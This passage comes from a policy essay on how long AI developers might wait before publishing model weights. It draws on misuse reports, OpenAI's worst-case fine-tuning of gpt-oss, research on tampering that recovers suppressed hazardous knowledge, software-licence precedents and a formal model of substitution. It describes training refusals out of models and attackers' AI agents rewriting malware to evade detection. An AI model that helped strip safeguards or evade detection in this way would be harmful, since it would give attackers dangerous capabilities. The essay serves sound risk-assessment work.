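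Taken at face value, these averages mean that another closed model overtakes a new leader after about seven weeks, and an open-weight model matches that leader after about four months. For the ten weeks in between, customers can pay for a better model, but the former leader is still stronger than any model with open weights.

### Comparing a delay with the gap

If a developer publishes its model's weights before open rivals match the model, it becomes the strongest open one until they catch up. Weights published after that usually add little to what people can already download. The table compares three delays for a closed model that leads at launch, using Epoch AI's average for general ability and the upper end of the hacking estimates.

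| Release delay | If rivals match the model in 4 months | If rivals match it in 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | Strongest open model for 2 months | Strongest open model for 5 months |
| 5 months | Rivals matched it 1 month ago | Strongest open model for 2 months |
| 9 months | Rivals matched it 5 months ago | Rivals matched it 2 months ago |

A general index can understate the risk of releasing a model after the five-month delay. The release adds nothing by that measure, but it could still give attackers hacking ability two months before they could otherwise download it.

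The wait also varies more than an average shows, because one strong open release can overtake several closed models at once. Raschka's figures imply that Claude Fable 5 came out on 9 June and that Kimi K3.1 Pro had passed it by 4 November, 148 days later. The same release matched Claude Fable 5.1 after 64 days. If Anthropic had published each model's weights after 100 days, Fable 5.1 would have added little to what people could download, while Fable 5 might have been the strongest open model for up to 48 days.

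A developer that isn't at the frontier may not need to wait at all before publishing its weights. When Amazon published Ergo, Kimi K3.1 Pro had already been available for 27 days and scored 14 points higher than Ergo. By contrast, on 3 December nobody knew how long an open model would take to match Claude Fable 5.2.

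## Does a period of hosted use reveal the risks of open weights?

A developer that waits for open rivals to catch up before publishing its weights observes months of hosted use in the meantime. These observations are a good guide to how people misuse the hosted model, but not to what they could do with the weights. To learn that, the developer has to attack its own model before publishing it, and few developers have reported doing so.

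### What a host learns

Companies' misuse reports are the best public record of what they learn from hosting models. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas, including hacking, fraud, surveillance and biological misuse. One group, which Anthropic labels GTG-20006 and associates with Russian state espionage, used Claude to target more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Its AI agents checked whether security products had detected its malware and, if so, kept rewriting it until it went undetected. A test of whether a model can break into one machine wouldn't have measured how easily such a group can replace its tools.

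Hosting also reveals weaknesses in safeguards. In a second case, suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group that steals data for ransom, stole a victim's key to an AI service. They used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Checks on who opens an account don't stop someone from using a stolen key. Anthropic separately studied 832 accounts it had banned for hacking-related misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, and changed how it detects high-risk users as a result.

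Better detection on the company's servers can't catch misuse of a downloaded copy. But the record of what attackers tried can help a developer that plans to publish the weights decide what to test first and which potential victims to warn.

Some of what a host learns applies directly to the weights. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues describe an example in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026). In April 2025, outsiders found that an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. A downloaded copy of the update would have behaved the same way. Ordinary use is especially informative about such behaviour because, as Tse and colleagues note, the most capable models increasingly recognise when they are being tested.

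A developer that hosts a model also learns what people use it for. OpenAI told the US government in 2024 that it couldn't predict in a laboratory all the ways people would use or abuse its technology, and that several years of hosting GPT-3 had taught it a lot about safety and misuse. Knowing who relies on a model, and for what, helps a developer judge the benefits of publishing it as well as the dangers.

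### What a host can't see

Anthropic found no malicious hacking on Claude Fable or Mythos, its most capable models. All the hacking cases in its report involved Haiku, Sonnet or Opus. But Anthropic says that safeguards greatly reduce what Fable and Mythos will do for a hacker, so hackers had good reason to use other models. The lack of cases therefore isn't evidence that their weights would be safe to publish. The better a host's safeguards work, the less its misuse record reveals about the model without them.

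Some attackers will avoid a monitored service, and others will use it only for the parts of a plan that look harmless. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a probable Russian influence operation that used ChatGPT to write video prompts, apparently for use with other models. OpenAI's 2026 report of the same title warns that attackers may use different models at different points in their work. When they do, each host sees only the work done on its own service.

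Rare attempts at misuse are hard to learn about even if a host sees everything. Suppose ten million people use a model for a year and none of them tries to build a biological weapon. The usual 95% upper limit on the true rate is then three divided by the number of people, or three in ten million. The next ten million users could therefore include three would-be attackers. Three attempts at fraud would hardly matter, but one of these attackers might be enough to start a pandemic. The calculation also holds only if people who download the weights resemble people who sign up for a monitored account, and they probably don't.

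Users of a hosted model normally can't retrain it, so the host doesn't see what retraining does to it. Tse and colleagues and *Beyond the Binary* both cite research in which well-meaning users accidentally weakened a model's safety training while fine-tuning it on ordinary data. For example, a school might fine-tune a model on its own course material and never notice that the model had become more willing to help with dangerous requests.

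People also build tools around a model after its launch. In November 2025 Anthropic described how a suspected state-backed group had organised AI agents to carry out attacks largely on their own. Ten months later it found that every type of attacker it investigated, including individuals, was using the same method. Publicly available software now supplies much of what they need. Anyone who assessed a model's usefulness to lone criminals before November 2025 would have done so without that software.

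Research that Casper and colleagues cite supports MIRI's warning that a model can turn out more capable than it looked. Training a model further on a few examples and letting it reason for longer produced abilities well beyond those its developer had advertised. Casper and colleagues call this unused potential a "capability overhang" and say that researchers don't understand it well for open-weight models.

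Tse and colleagues say a model should be tested again when its training, its tools or the way it is released changes. By that standard, a developer that publishes the weights of a model it has been hosting can't rely on its old assessment, even if the model itself hasn't changed.

### OpenAI's attack on its own model

Before it published gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous somebody else could make it. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, considered an attacker with machine-learning expertise, good training software and at least a million dollars' worth of computing, who could retrain gpt-oss extensively but couldn't build a similar model from scratch. To simulate this attacker, they retrained the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, using OpenAI's most effective training methods. They trained it to stop refusing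 requests, to do better at biology with the help of a web browser, and to do better at hacking, using 264 practice puzzles.

Retraining cut refusals almost to zero, and the model kept its general ability. Test scores rose most where the model had been refusing to answer. On written questions about biological threats, the version that OpenAI planned to release scored zero because it declined to answer. The retrained version beat the human experts' score of about 20%, but it did worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.

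The retrained gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3, a closed OpenAI model of the time, on one biology test and lower on the others. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, helped run four more tests. On average, the retrained model did about as well as o3 on these, and three to five points better than the open model DeepSeek R1-0528.

Retraining helped much less with hacking. It raised the score on professional-level puzzles slightly, by less than the margin of error, and left it below o3's. In five simulated networks, every model tested scored zero unless it was given hints. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to ending refusals and using the browser. Neither helped with hacking, since gpt-oss had never refused those tasks and seldom found anything useful online. Ordinary tests of gpt-oss would therefore have given a close estimate of the retrained model's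 hacking scores but badly underestimated its biology scores.

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that even the retrained model didn't reach the company's "High" level in either field, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). In biology, "High" means giving novices real help in making known threats. Wallace and colleagues thought the release might add slightly to the biological abilities of existing open models, and say their findings contributed to the decision to release the model.

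The study doesn't establish a firm upper limit on what gpt-oss can do. Its training data was small and incomplete, with no examples of newly discovered flaws in real software, and its tools were basic, so a real attacker might get better results from the model. But the study probably overstates how much gpt-oss added to what other open models could already do, because Wallace and colleagues didn't retrain DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 or Qwen3 Thinking.

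They also estimated that the retrained model would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve three quarters of the professional puzzles. That many attempts could be practical for someone searching a copy of a program's code for flaws, but on a live system they would probably give the attacker away. A model's host might also notice hundreds of attempts, but no host monitors a model running on the attacker's own computers.

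The result also depends on what OpenAI assumed about the attacker. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* argues that developers should state such assumptions before they test, and proposes six attributes to specify, including how much time the attacker has. OpenAI specified money and skill in some detail but assumed only the techniques available in 2025, while someone who downloaded gpt-oss that August can still be working on it today with newer techniques.

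Gpt-oss's score of zero on the simulated networks is the finding most likely to become outdated. The model often failed there for reasons that had little to do with hacking, such as misjudging time limits, mishandling its tools and abandoning promising approaches too early. Wallace and colleagues note that other researchers have improved models' results with software that keeps track of a plan and divides up the work. Better software of that kind could raise the score of the copies of gpt-oss that people already have.

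### Inkling with its refusals trained away

Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes a similar check on Inkling and Inkling-Small, two open models that the American company released in 2026. The company first ran its own tests, which covered weapons and hacking, many other kinds of harmful request, and prompts in 17 languages with text, images and audio. It also gave early access to four outside organisations, including FAR.AI, which looked for dangerous abilities in weapons and hacking, and Apollo Research, which looked for scheming and sabotage.

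Then the company retrained copies of both models to comply with harmful requests, and repeated the weapons and hacking tests. The copies gave no new help with those tasks and remained comparable to existing open models. Thinking Machines concluded that publishing Inkling was unlikely to add materially to the risk from existing open models.

This is weaker evidence than OpenAI's. The post reports conclusions rather than scores, so outsiders can't tell how close the results were. According to the post, the retraining only made the models comply with requests, whereas OpenAI also tried to make its model better at the dangerous tasks. A model that complies but performs poorly might improve if someone trained it on those tasks.

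The conclusion also depends on a marginal-risk comparison between Inkling and models that people could already download. That comparison was possible because neither Inkling model was at the frontier. A developer that publishes its former flagship before open rivals have matched it would have no similar open model for comparison. Thinking Machines says that its approach will need to change as its models get closer to the frontier.

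### Why prompts aren't enough

A developer might hope to find the same dangers with less effort by prompting the unmodified model more cleverly. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) compares prompting with tampering, which means altering the model's weights or its internal activity. The team took 65 versions of a small Llama 3 model in which researchers had used eight methods to suppress hazardous biology knowledge, then tried to recover that knowledge with five prompt-based attacks and six tampering attacks.

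Testing with prompts can miss most of the knowledge that remains in a model. The original model answered 70% of the multiple-choice biology questions correctly. After one of the suppression methods, it answered 24% correctly, about what guessing would give. The best prompt-based attack raised this to 38%, and the best tampering attack raised it to 71%. A tester who relied on prompts would have thought that most of the knowledge was gone, even though tampering could recover all of it.

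On 64 of the 65 versions, the better of two fine-tuning attacks recovered at least as much of the suppressed capability as the best prompt-based attack. Che and colleagues then added prompt-based attacks that AISI had kept secret from most of the team, and fine-tuning still did at least as well on 60 versions. One suppression method mostly resisted tampering, but it left the model barely able to write fluently.

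All 65 versions came from one small model, and larger ones may behave differently. The experiment also measured only how easily attackers recover knowledge a model already has, not how far they can teach it something new, which was the harder part of OpenAI's study.

Still, the finding is directly relevant to late publication, because a host mostly sees people trying to get past its safeguards with prompts. If they fail for a year, the host learns that its model resists prompts, but Che and colleagues' results show that a model can do that without resisting retraining at all.

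Few developers run such tests before publishing. Casper and colleagues knew of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported them. The methods aren't settled either. *TamperBench* (2026) offers a common toolkit for comparing results from different laboratories, and tests 21 open-weight models against nine kinds of tampering attack. But *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) finds it still unclear how to estimate a model's worst-case behaviour rigorously.

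Even extensive testing may not clearly establish the risks of the strongest models. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* reports that Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and couldn't confidently rule out that it would help moderately resourced states develop weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic could keep hosting the model behind safeguards while this remained uncertain.

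### Hosted fine-tuning

Some companies let customers retrain a model without handing over its weights. Customers of Thinking Machines' Tinker service, for example, use their own data and training methods to train models on the company's servers. A developer that offers such a service can learn more than it would from ordinary hosting, including how often harmless training weakens refusals, which specialised skills customers manage to add, and whether anyone is training the model for something harmful.

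A host that blocks harmful training data protects the public but learns less about the risks, because it doesn't find out what that data would have done. Casper and colleagues expect a developer that uses hosted fine-tuning as a step towards publication to leave the data mostly unrestricted, so that it sees realistic misuse. They add that malicious users would then have little reason to disguise what they are doing. That seems optimistic, because a criminal might still worry about a ban or the police, and could wait for the download instead. Thinking Machines lists being able to keep guardrails in place as one advantage of hosted fine-tuning.

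A developer that restricts what customers can train a hosted model on could still uncover some of the risks by letting a few vetted testers train it on anything. Even so, hosted fine-tuning doesn't show what happens when someone merges the model with another one, connects it to private tools or works on it for three years without paying for each attempt. It also carries more risk than hosting without fine-tuning, since customers can make the model more capable of harm than they could with prompts alone.

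### What time settles

Hosting a model for a period is enough to answer questions about its ordinary use. After many people have used it for some months, the developer will know the common kinds of misuse, the safeguards that often fail and the odd behaviour that its testers missed. It will learn less from further months unless the customers or their tools change.

A developer that hosts a model for a year learns little about what the model can do once someone has removed its refusals and trained it to cause harm, unless the developer also runs a worst-case fine-tuning test. OpenAI investigated this for gpt-oss before releasing the weights.

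Learning how later tools and techniques affect a model takes both time and tests. Suppose the retrained model completes 20% of a set of dangerous tasks at launch. A year later the developer repeats the test using the tools and techniques that have appeared since, and the same weights complete 35%. Improvements made elsewhere have added 15 points. If the developer considers 50% too dangerous and the gains continue at the same pace, copies published now would reach that level in about a year. One year's gain is weak evidence of the next year's, but the developer couldn't have measured it without the test at launch.

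## How could the length of the delay be set?

A developer can set the delay in three ways. Under a fixed delay, it publishes the weights after a set period, such as twelve months. Under a successor trigger, it publishes them when it releases its next model. Under an evidence-based trigger, it publishes them when test results for the model or defences in the wider world meet a stated condition, however long that takes.

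Software companies have used three kinds of delay before making their source code, the text that programmers write and edit, open source. *Delayed Open Source Publication* (Schoen, Vasile and Fogel, 2024), a survey for the Open Source Initiative, describes companies that opened their code after a fixed time, after an event such as the launch of the next version, or once a condition was met, such as finding funding. Fixed times are now much more common than events, and companies that set conditions don't always end up publishing. Nearly all of these companies were protecting their income, so their experience is a better guide to how such rules work than to how long a safety delay should last.

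### Fixed delays

The most popular licence with a built-in delay is the Business Source License (BSL), which the database company MariaDB wrote in 2016. A company that uses it publishes its code immediately but can charge anyone who uses the code in production (for real work rather than testing). The company also names a "change date", when everyone gets the code under an open-source licence. The licence text, reproduced in SPDX's *Business Source License 1.1*, caps the delay at four years from each version's first publication, even if the company named a later date.

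Schoen and colleagues list sixteen well-known projects that use the BSL. Seven of them make each version open source four years after release, four do so after three years, and one, ArcticDB, after two. DragonflyDB's stated delay is five years, though the licence's maximum should reduce that to four.

MariaDB's *Adopting and Developing BSL Software* says the right period depends on how quickly the software changes, and recommends four years for most products and less for fast-moving ones. Sentry, which makes error-tracking software, thought four years was so long that it "almost might as well be 100 years". It had been using three years, and decided that was probably too long as well. In 2023 it wrote its own licence with a two-year delay, which *Introducing the Functional Source License* describes as long enough to hold off competitors and short enough to protect users if the company neglects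 the product. Neither company gives a calculation for its figure.

A fixed date is attractive mainly because everyone can plan around it. A hospital that wants to run a model on its own machines knows when it can start, and the people building defences have a deadline. The date also holds if the owner loses interest. Armin Ronacher, a programmer, gives the example of Xapian, an old search library whose original code is still under its first licence. If the owner had used Sentry's licence, the code would have become freely usable long ago.

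BSL code is public from the first day, so only the legal permission changes on the change date. The weights of a hosted model, however, are on the developer's servers, and permission to use them is useless to people who don't have the file. The developer still has to upload it, so a legally enforceable promise matters more for weights than for code.

The BSL's four years are also a maximum. They protect customers from depending on one company forever, and the company may open its code sooner. A safety delay needs a minimum, because a developer that promises to publish its weights "within twelve months" can do so after two and still keep its promise.

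The larger problem is that AI can advance much further in some twelve-month periods than in others. GPT-4 led Epoch AI's index for 352 days, so under a twelve-month rule OpenAI would have published the model's weights about two weeks after it lost the lead. Later leading models typically stayed ahead for about seven weeks, so their developers would have waited another ten months after losing the lead.

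The advantage defenders get from stronger models would also vary. Mozilla estimates that the length of task the best closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months, so it grows by a factor of 2^(12/5.5), or about 4.5, in twelve months. The factor would be about 2 if the doubling time rose to eleven months, and 16 if it fell to three. If progress among open models stalled, a developer could reach the end of its twelve months with a model still far stronger than anything people could download.

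A developer that delays publication for commercial reasons may also drop the delay once it stops earning money. Ghostscript, a program for displaying and printing documents, was one of the earliest cases that Schoen and colleagues found. Its makers sold each new version to companies and published it under an open licence about a year later. They dropped the delay in 2006 because it made little difference to whether customers paid. For an AI developer, a similar discovery would remove the reason to wait without making the model any safer. Schoen and colleagues think delays are most useful to a company when its software is developing quickly and customers will pay for the latest features. Frontier AI currently fits both conditions well.

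A company can also manipulate a fixed delay by choosing when it starts. Materialize, another database project, uses a bot to update its change date every day, so its newest code is always four years from becoming open. This does little harm under the BSL, because each earlier version keeps its own date. But an AI developer that updates a hosted model every month, and restarts the twelve months each time, would never have to publish it. It could also label the first six months a "preview" and start counting afterwards. To prevent this, the delay would have to run from the first day the public could use the model, and every substantial update would need its own date.

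### Successor triggers

id Software, the company behind the video games Doom and Quake, spent more than a decade publishing its old technology after it had built something newer. Each game ran on an engine, the underlying program that draws the world and handles movement, and id also sold licences for its engines to other studios. Kepley, in *How we almost lost Doom 3 and id for good*, describes the practice as releasing the source code once id had launched its next generation of engine. A reader's comment under Tom's Hardware's *id Software Finally Releases Edited Doom 3 Source Code* points out that the wait grew each time.

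| Game whose engine id published | Game released | Game with the next engine | Source code published | Total wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quake | 1996 | Quake II, 1997 | 1999 | 3 years |
| Quake II | 1997 | Quake III Arena, 1999 | 2001 | 4 years |
| Quake III Arena | 1999 | Doom 3, 2004 | 2005 | 6 years |
| Doom 3 | 2004 | Rage, 2011 | 2011 | 7 years |

The waits grew mainly because each new engine took longer to arrive. Sometimes id also published later than it could have. It released the code for Quake two years after Quake II came out.

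If release is tied to the launch of a successor model rather than to a fixed date, the developer will have something better to sell by the time it has to give the old model away, so it is more likely to keep its word. It can also offer the stronger model to defenders. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has made release promises of this kind about its Grok models.

But an old product can still earn money after its successor comes out. id's lead programmer, John Carmack, meant to publish the Quake III code by the end of 2004, after Doom 3 had come out. Then another company paid hundreds of thousands of dollars for full rights to the code. Balci's *Quake-3-Quellcode erst später als geplant* reports that Carmack thought it would be "poor form" to give it away a few months later. He had previously waited until the last paying studio had shipped its game, but it was getting harder to tell when that had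 happened because studios kept building on old code. Half-Life 2, a 2004 game from another company, still contained pieces of the original Quake. BetaNews' *Carmack* (2005) reported in January that there was no new date, and the code came out that August.

AI developers could have the same difficulty. Customers may have built products on the old model and still be paying for it. If the developer made the new model by training the old one further, publishing the old weights would also give competitors a head start on copying the new one.

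AI companies release new models much faster than id released engines. Under a successor trigger, which opens each model when the next one comes out, faster releases mean shorter delays, so defenders would have the least time to prepare when models were improving fastest. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and Fable 5.1 on 1 September, so this rule would have opened Fable 5 after 84 days. Fable 5 could then have been the strongest open model for up to 64 days, until the open model Kimi K3.1 Pro passed it on 4 November. Meta replaced Muse Spark 1.2 after only 28 days.

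Those dates assume that a change from 5 to 5.1 counts as a new model. If only Fable 6 counted, Anthropic would still have been holding the Fable 5 weights when Fable 5.2 came out in December. The developer chooses the names, so it can largely choose the date. It can publish early by giving a minor update a new number, or avoid publishing by calling a much better model part of a different product line or using it only internally. A tighter rule would define a successor by performance, for example as any model from the same developer that beats the old one by a stated margin on a named test. Even then, the developer could hold back a new model to avoid publishing the old one's weights.

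A successor might also never come. The developers of KDE, a free desktop system, planned for this in the 1990s, when they built it on Qt, a toolkit owned by the company Trolltech. Their agreement let a foundation release Qt under an open licence if Trolltech largely stopped developing it for over a year. A successor trigger for AI models would need a similar clause.

id's own practice ended after Doom 3. Weber (2011), in *id Software to release Doom 3 source code*, reported that the company would open the engine behind Rage only when it no longer used it for official projects, perhaps ten years later. That engine and all of id's later ones remain closed. id had broken no agreement, because it had usually made no public commitment to publish on any schedule, which is why Schoen and colleagues don't treat it as a core example of delayed publication.

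Even when a developer publishes as expected, a successor doesn't protect people who still use the old product. On Christmas Day 1999, a few days after id published the Quake code, Carmack (1999) acknowledged complaints that the release was letting people cheat in online games. Quake was outdated for id, but plenty of people still played it. Carmack thought the problem could be fixed with closed programs that would check each player's copy of the game before letting it join, but nobody had written them yet. Building the defence after the release is acceptable for a game, but not for a model that can attack hospital computers.

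### Evidence-based triggers

An evidence-based trigger makes the developer wait until defences are ready. Thinking Machines proposes that a developer ask both whether the model is safe and whether the "ecosystem" is ready for it, meaning the organisations that would have to patch their systems, catch attacks and build defensive tools. The developer would then choose the most open form of access that the evidence supports, and reconsider as the evidence changes.

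The framework includes several kinds of access short of publication, each with its own purpose:

- Selected defenders use the model on the developer's servers to find and fix weaknesses before the public gets it. Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos Preview in a programme called Project Glasswing.
- Vetted defenders fine-tune the model to build new tools. The winning team in a US government contest for automated security, for example, fine-tuned a model to find and repair software flaws.
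- Vetted safety researchers examine the model's weights and internal workings. Researchers discovered how easily people can remove a model's refusals only because they had open weights to study.
- The public uses the model under monitoring, so that the developer can see how people misuse it.

Widening access helps defenders learn, but also increases the number of people who could misuse the model. Thinking Machines wants developers to move through the stages quickly, because what defenders learn from one model may soon be out of date. It also says that the stages don't automatically end with open weights. (The company sells hosted fine-tuning, so it would do well out of models that never got any further.)

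*Beyond the Binary*, from the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, proposes something similar but sorts models by risk. Anyone could download the weights of a model rated low-risk under a credible standard. If a model exceeded the safety threshold but had clear scientific value, only vetted researchers could download its weights, much as they now apply for access to medical data in the UK Biobank. Others might work with the model in a "sandbox", a controlled environment where they never handle the weights. If no form of release was safe, the developer wouldn't release the weights. If someone reassessed each model regularly, the tiers would also determine when weights are released, since a model could move to a more open tier as defences improved.

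Neither proposal specifies what test result would be good enough. Thinking Machines says it hasn't settled what evidence should justify moving from one stage to the next, how to treat uncertainty, or how to measure whether the ecosystem is ready. *Beyond the Binary* proposes that government AI safety institutes set the thresholds. It recommends the UK institute's "safety case" approach, in which a developer makes precise claims about a model's safety and supports them with evidence and argument. That would make the reasoning easier to check, but somebody would still have to decide how much risk to accept.

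The choice of default could matter more than the threshold. Tests of the strongest models often neither show a dangerous ability nor rule one out. After such a result, a rule to publish unless there is evidence of danger would release the weights, while a rule to publish only with evidence of safety would keep them private, possibly forever. Both rules are "evidence-based", so a developer could promise an evidence-based decision without saying which rule it meant.

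At present, each developer judges its own models, and the results can be inconsistent. In 2025 Anthropic warned that Claude Opus 4 might help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and kept its weights private, as it does with all its models. *Beyond the Binary* notes that DeepSeek had published an updated R1 that scored higher than Opus 4 on general benchmarks. Those benchmarks don't measure weapons risk, so DeepSeek may have been right to publish, but outsiders couldn't tell without comparable tests of that risk.

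OpenAI tested gpt-oss more thoroughly, but also made the final decision itself. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel call its approach a "moving target" because OpenAI compared the model with whatever else was available and nobody outside the company oversaw the decision.

Independent judges wouldn't always agree on when a developer could publish. *Beyond the Binary* describes two expert reports on AI and biological weapons, from the US National Academies and the RAND Corporation. Both found that making such a weapon still required considerable expertise. But the National Academies mostly studied specialised biology software, while RAND studied general-purpose models and was much more worried about how quickly they were improving. A body that would let a developer publish based on the National Academies report might tell it to wait if it relied on RAND's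 instead.

A developer that decides for itself whether a vague release condition has been met can reach almost any answer it wants. It can choose easy tests if it wants the publicity of an open release, or keep finding that society isn't ready if the old model still makes money. An outside judge would help with both problems, as would writing down the tests, the pass mark and the review dates before launch.

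The condition might also never be met. *Beyond the Binary* acknowledges this and raises the question of whether some models will eventually be too capable to open safely in any form, which would leave most of the world without access to them. Thinking Machines hopes to avoid this partly by making models less dangerous. Much of the biology that matters for weapons consists of specific facts from particular documents, which a developer could leave out of the training data. Early research found that this lowered scores on tests of dangerous knowledge without affecting unrelated abilities, though a capable model might still infer the missing facts. The method also can't be applied to a model that has already been trained, so a developer that wants to publish its model eventually would have to plan for that before training it.

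### One model under each rule

Different ways of setting the delay can give release dates months apart. In an invented example, a developer starts hosting a model called Alder on 1 March. Open-weight rivals match it on general tests on 1 July, and the developer releases a successor on 1 August. Open-weight rivals don't match Alder's hacking ability until 1 October, and that seven-month gap is about what AISI found on its simulated networks. Alder can also find flaws in widely used hospital software, and the manufacturers finish fixing them in mid-November.

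Under the evidence-based rule, the developer retests Alder every three months. It will publish the weights once the manufacturers have fixed the hospital flaws and a copy of Alder retrained for hacking does no better than the best open model. Both conditions hold for the first time at the test on 1 December. To keep the example simple, the developer publishes the same day.

| Rule | Weights published | General ability | Hacking ability | Hospital flaws |
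|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successor trigger | 1 August | Rivals matched it 1 month ago | 2 months ahead of rivals | Not fixed |
| Evidence-based trigger | 1 December | Rivals matched it 5 months ago | Rivals matched it 2 months ago | Fixed |
| Twelve-month fixed delay | 1 March, a year after launch | Rivals matched it 8 months ago | Rivals matched it 5 months ago | Fixed |

The successor trigger is the riskiest in this case. It gives attackers Alder's hacking ability two months before they could download a similar model elsewhere, while hospitals are still vulnerable. From October they could use a rival open model against the same hospitals, so Alder accounts for only part of the danger. By December, publishing Alder adds little risk. Waiting until March adds almost no further safety, though the public would have known the date from the start.

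The evidence-based rule would have worked less well if the developer had promised to publish when open models matched Alder on general tests. It would then have published the weights on 1 July, three months before rivals matched Alder at hacking.

The order also changes if events go differently. If a successor came after two months instead of five, the developer would publish on 1 May, when Alder was still two months ahead of open rivals in general ability and five months ahead in hacking. If rivals needed fifteen months to match Alder's hacking ability, the twelve-month rule would also be unsafe, because the developer would publish three months before they caught up. Under the evidence-based rule, the developer would still be waiting at that point.

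That rule can also keep a model closed for no good reason. If some hospitals never installed the fixes, the developer would never publish Alder. But after 1 October anyone could attack those hospitals with another open model, so keeping Alder private would protect almost nobody. A better rule would drop the hospital requirement once equally capable open models were available, unless the developer had reason to think that Alder would still make attacks easier.

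### Combining the rules

Combining a minimum period with a test avoids some of these failures. If Alder's developer had to wait at least six months and also pass the test, it would still publish on 1 December. The minimum would matter more for a model that passed every test at launch, since it would give people time to discover new kinds of misuse and better ways of retraining the model. A minimum period with a successor trigger would be weaker, because the developer would publish on 1 September, when Alder was still a month ahead in hacking and the hospitals hadn't been fixed.

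A maximum period would stop the developer from waiting forever. The BSL sets a four-year maximum, and Qt's owners agreed to publish open versions no more than twelve months after the commercial ones. But if a model is still dangerous at the deadline, the developer has to either publish it or break its promise. It would be safer to require a review at the deadline instead of automatic release. After eighteen months, for example, the developer would have to publish its test results and let an outside body decide whether to extend the delay. During an extension, vetted researchers could get access, as *Beyond the Binary* suggests for high-risk models.

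The waiting period could also come after the test. North Road, a mapping software company, promised to open each part of one product exactly six months after sponsors had pledged enough money for it. An AI developer could announce that its model had passed and then wait three months before publishing, so that outsiders could challenge the result and defenders could make final preparations. For Alder, that would mean an announcement on 1 December and publication on 1 March, the same day as under the twelve-month rule. If somebody found a serious problem in January, the developer could still keep the weights private.

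## When does a delay protect anyone?

A delay protects people only if defences are in place before attackers get the same capability another way. Daniel Commey models this race formally in a 2026 preprint, *Who Does Withholding Delay?*. A state agency that can steal a model's weights, or download a rival's, loses little when one developer withholds its weights. A small hospital may have neither option, so the delay can hold up defenders for longer than the attackers it is aimed at.

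### The actors and their choices

Commey divides the people who might use a dangerous capability into three groups. Sophisticated attackers, such as state agencies and organised criminals, have the means to look for a substitute when a developer withholds its model. Opportunistic attackers use whatever is cheap and easy to get, so public access increases their number. Defenders are the many companies, public bodies and volunteer programmers who protect their own systems or maintain software that others rely on.

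A developer has finished a model that is useful for both attack and defence, and picks one of four policies:

- **Controlled access:** the developer hosts the model or approves each user, and never publishes the weights.
- **Defender-first window:** selected defenders get the model immediately, and everyone gets the weights after a set period.
- **Safeguarded open weights:** the developer publishes immediately, with the usual refusals in place.
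- **Minimally restricted open weights:** the developer publishes immediately, with few safeguards.

Late publication most resembles Commey's defender-first window, but the two aren't identical. During Meta's 71-day delay, for example, any customer could pay to use Muse Spark, whereas only chosen defenders have the model during Commey's window.

When a developer withholds its model, each group finds a substitute at some rate. For sophisticated attackers, Commey uses an illustrative rate of 0.95 a year, which gives them about a 0.26% chance of finding one each day, however long they have been looking. Their average wait is one divided by the rate, or 1.05 years. Defenders have a rate of 0.70, so they wait 1.43 years on average. If a group can try several independent routes, such as theft, copying a hosted model's behaviour or waiting for a foreign release, its overall rate is the sum of the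 rates for each route.

A substitute only has to be good enough for a particular task. A model that can find software flaws may be no use for running a whole break-in.

### Who gets access first?

At those rates, if the model is withheld, sophisticated attackers find a substitute about four and a half months before defenders do, on average. Commey proves more generally that restriction leaves attackers with more access than defenders if and only if attackers find substitutes faster.

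The proof adds up the time each group has the capability, counting later years for less. If ρ is the yearly discount rate, a group that gets a substitute at time T has discounted access worth e^(−ρT)/ρ. Averaging over all the possible values of T, for a group that finds substitutes at rate λ, gives

A = λ / (ρ(λ + ρ)).

Access (A) increases with λ, so the faster group always has more of it. With Commey's discount rate of 0.35, attackers get 2.09 discounted years of access and defenders get 1.90. Immediate publication would give both groups 2.86.

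Publication would give attackers more access too, so the decision also depends on how much each group gains and what it does with the capability. After t years, publication has added q × e^(−λt) to a group's expected capability, where q is how useful the model is to that group and e^(−λt) is the chance that the group still wouldn't have found a substitute without publication. The table shows the gain after one year in three cases. The first uses Commey's illustrative rates and assumes the model is equally useful to each group. The other two are counterexamples from the preprint.

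| Case | Attackers' rate | Defenders' rate | Gain to attackers | Gain to defenders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers are slightly faster | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.39 | 0.50 |
| Defenders are much faster | 0.2 | 1.5 | 0.82 | 0.22 |
| Attackers are faster, and the model is five times as useful to them | 2 | 0.5 | 0.68 | 0.61 |

In the third case attackers find substitutes four times as fast as defenders, yet publication still helps them more.

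The table also leaves out opportunistic attackers. They would rarely find a substitute on their own, so they gain almost the full value of the model. Refusals that an expert can remove may still deter many of them, which is why Commey treats safeguarded and minimally restricted weights as different policies. Refusals also hinder honest users, so they are worth having only if they prevent more harm than they cause.

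In a simplified version of the model, the choice between publication and permanent control can depend on whether sophisticated attackers find a substitute faster than a threshold rate. Let θ be control's advantage over publication if these attackers could never find a substitute, as a fraction of the harm they would do with immediate access. If θ is between 0 and 1, publication is better once the rate at which they find a substitute exceeds ρθ/(1 − θ). With θ = 0.6 and ρ = 0.35, the threshold is 0.525 a year, so publication is better if they take less than about 1.9 years on average. If opportunistic misuse is bad enough, θ is above 1 and control is better however quickly sophisticated attackers find a substitute. If the benefits of openness are large enough, θ is below 0 and publication is always better.

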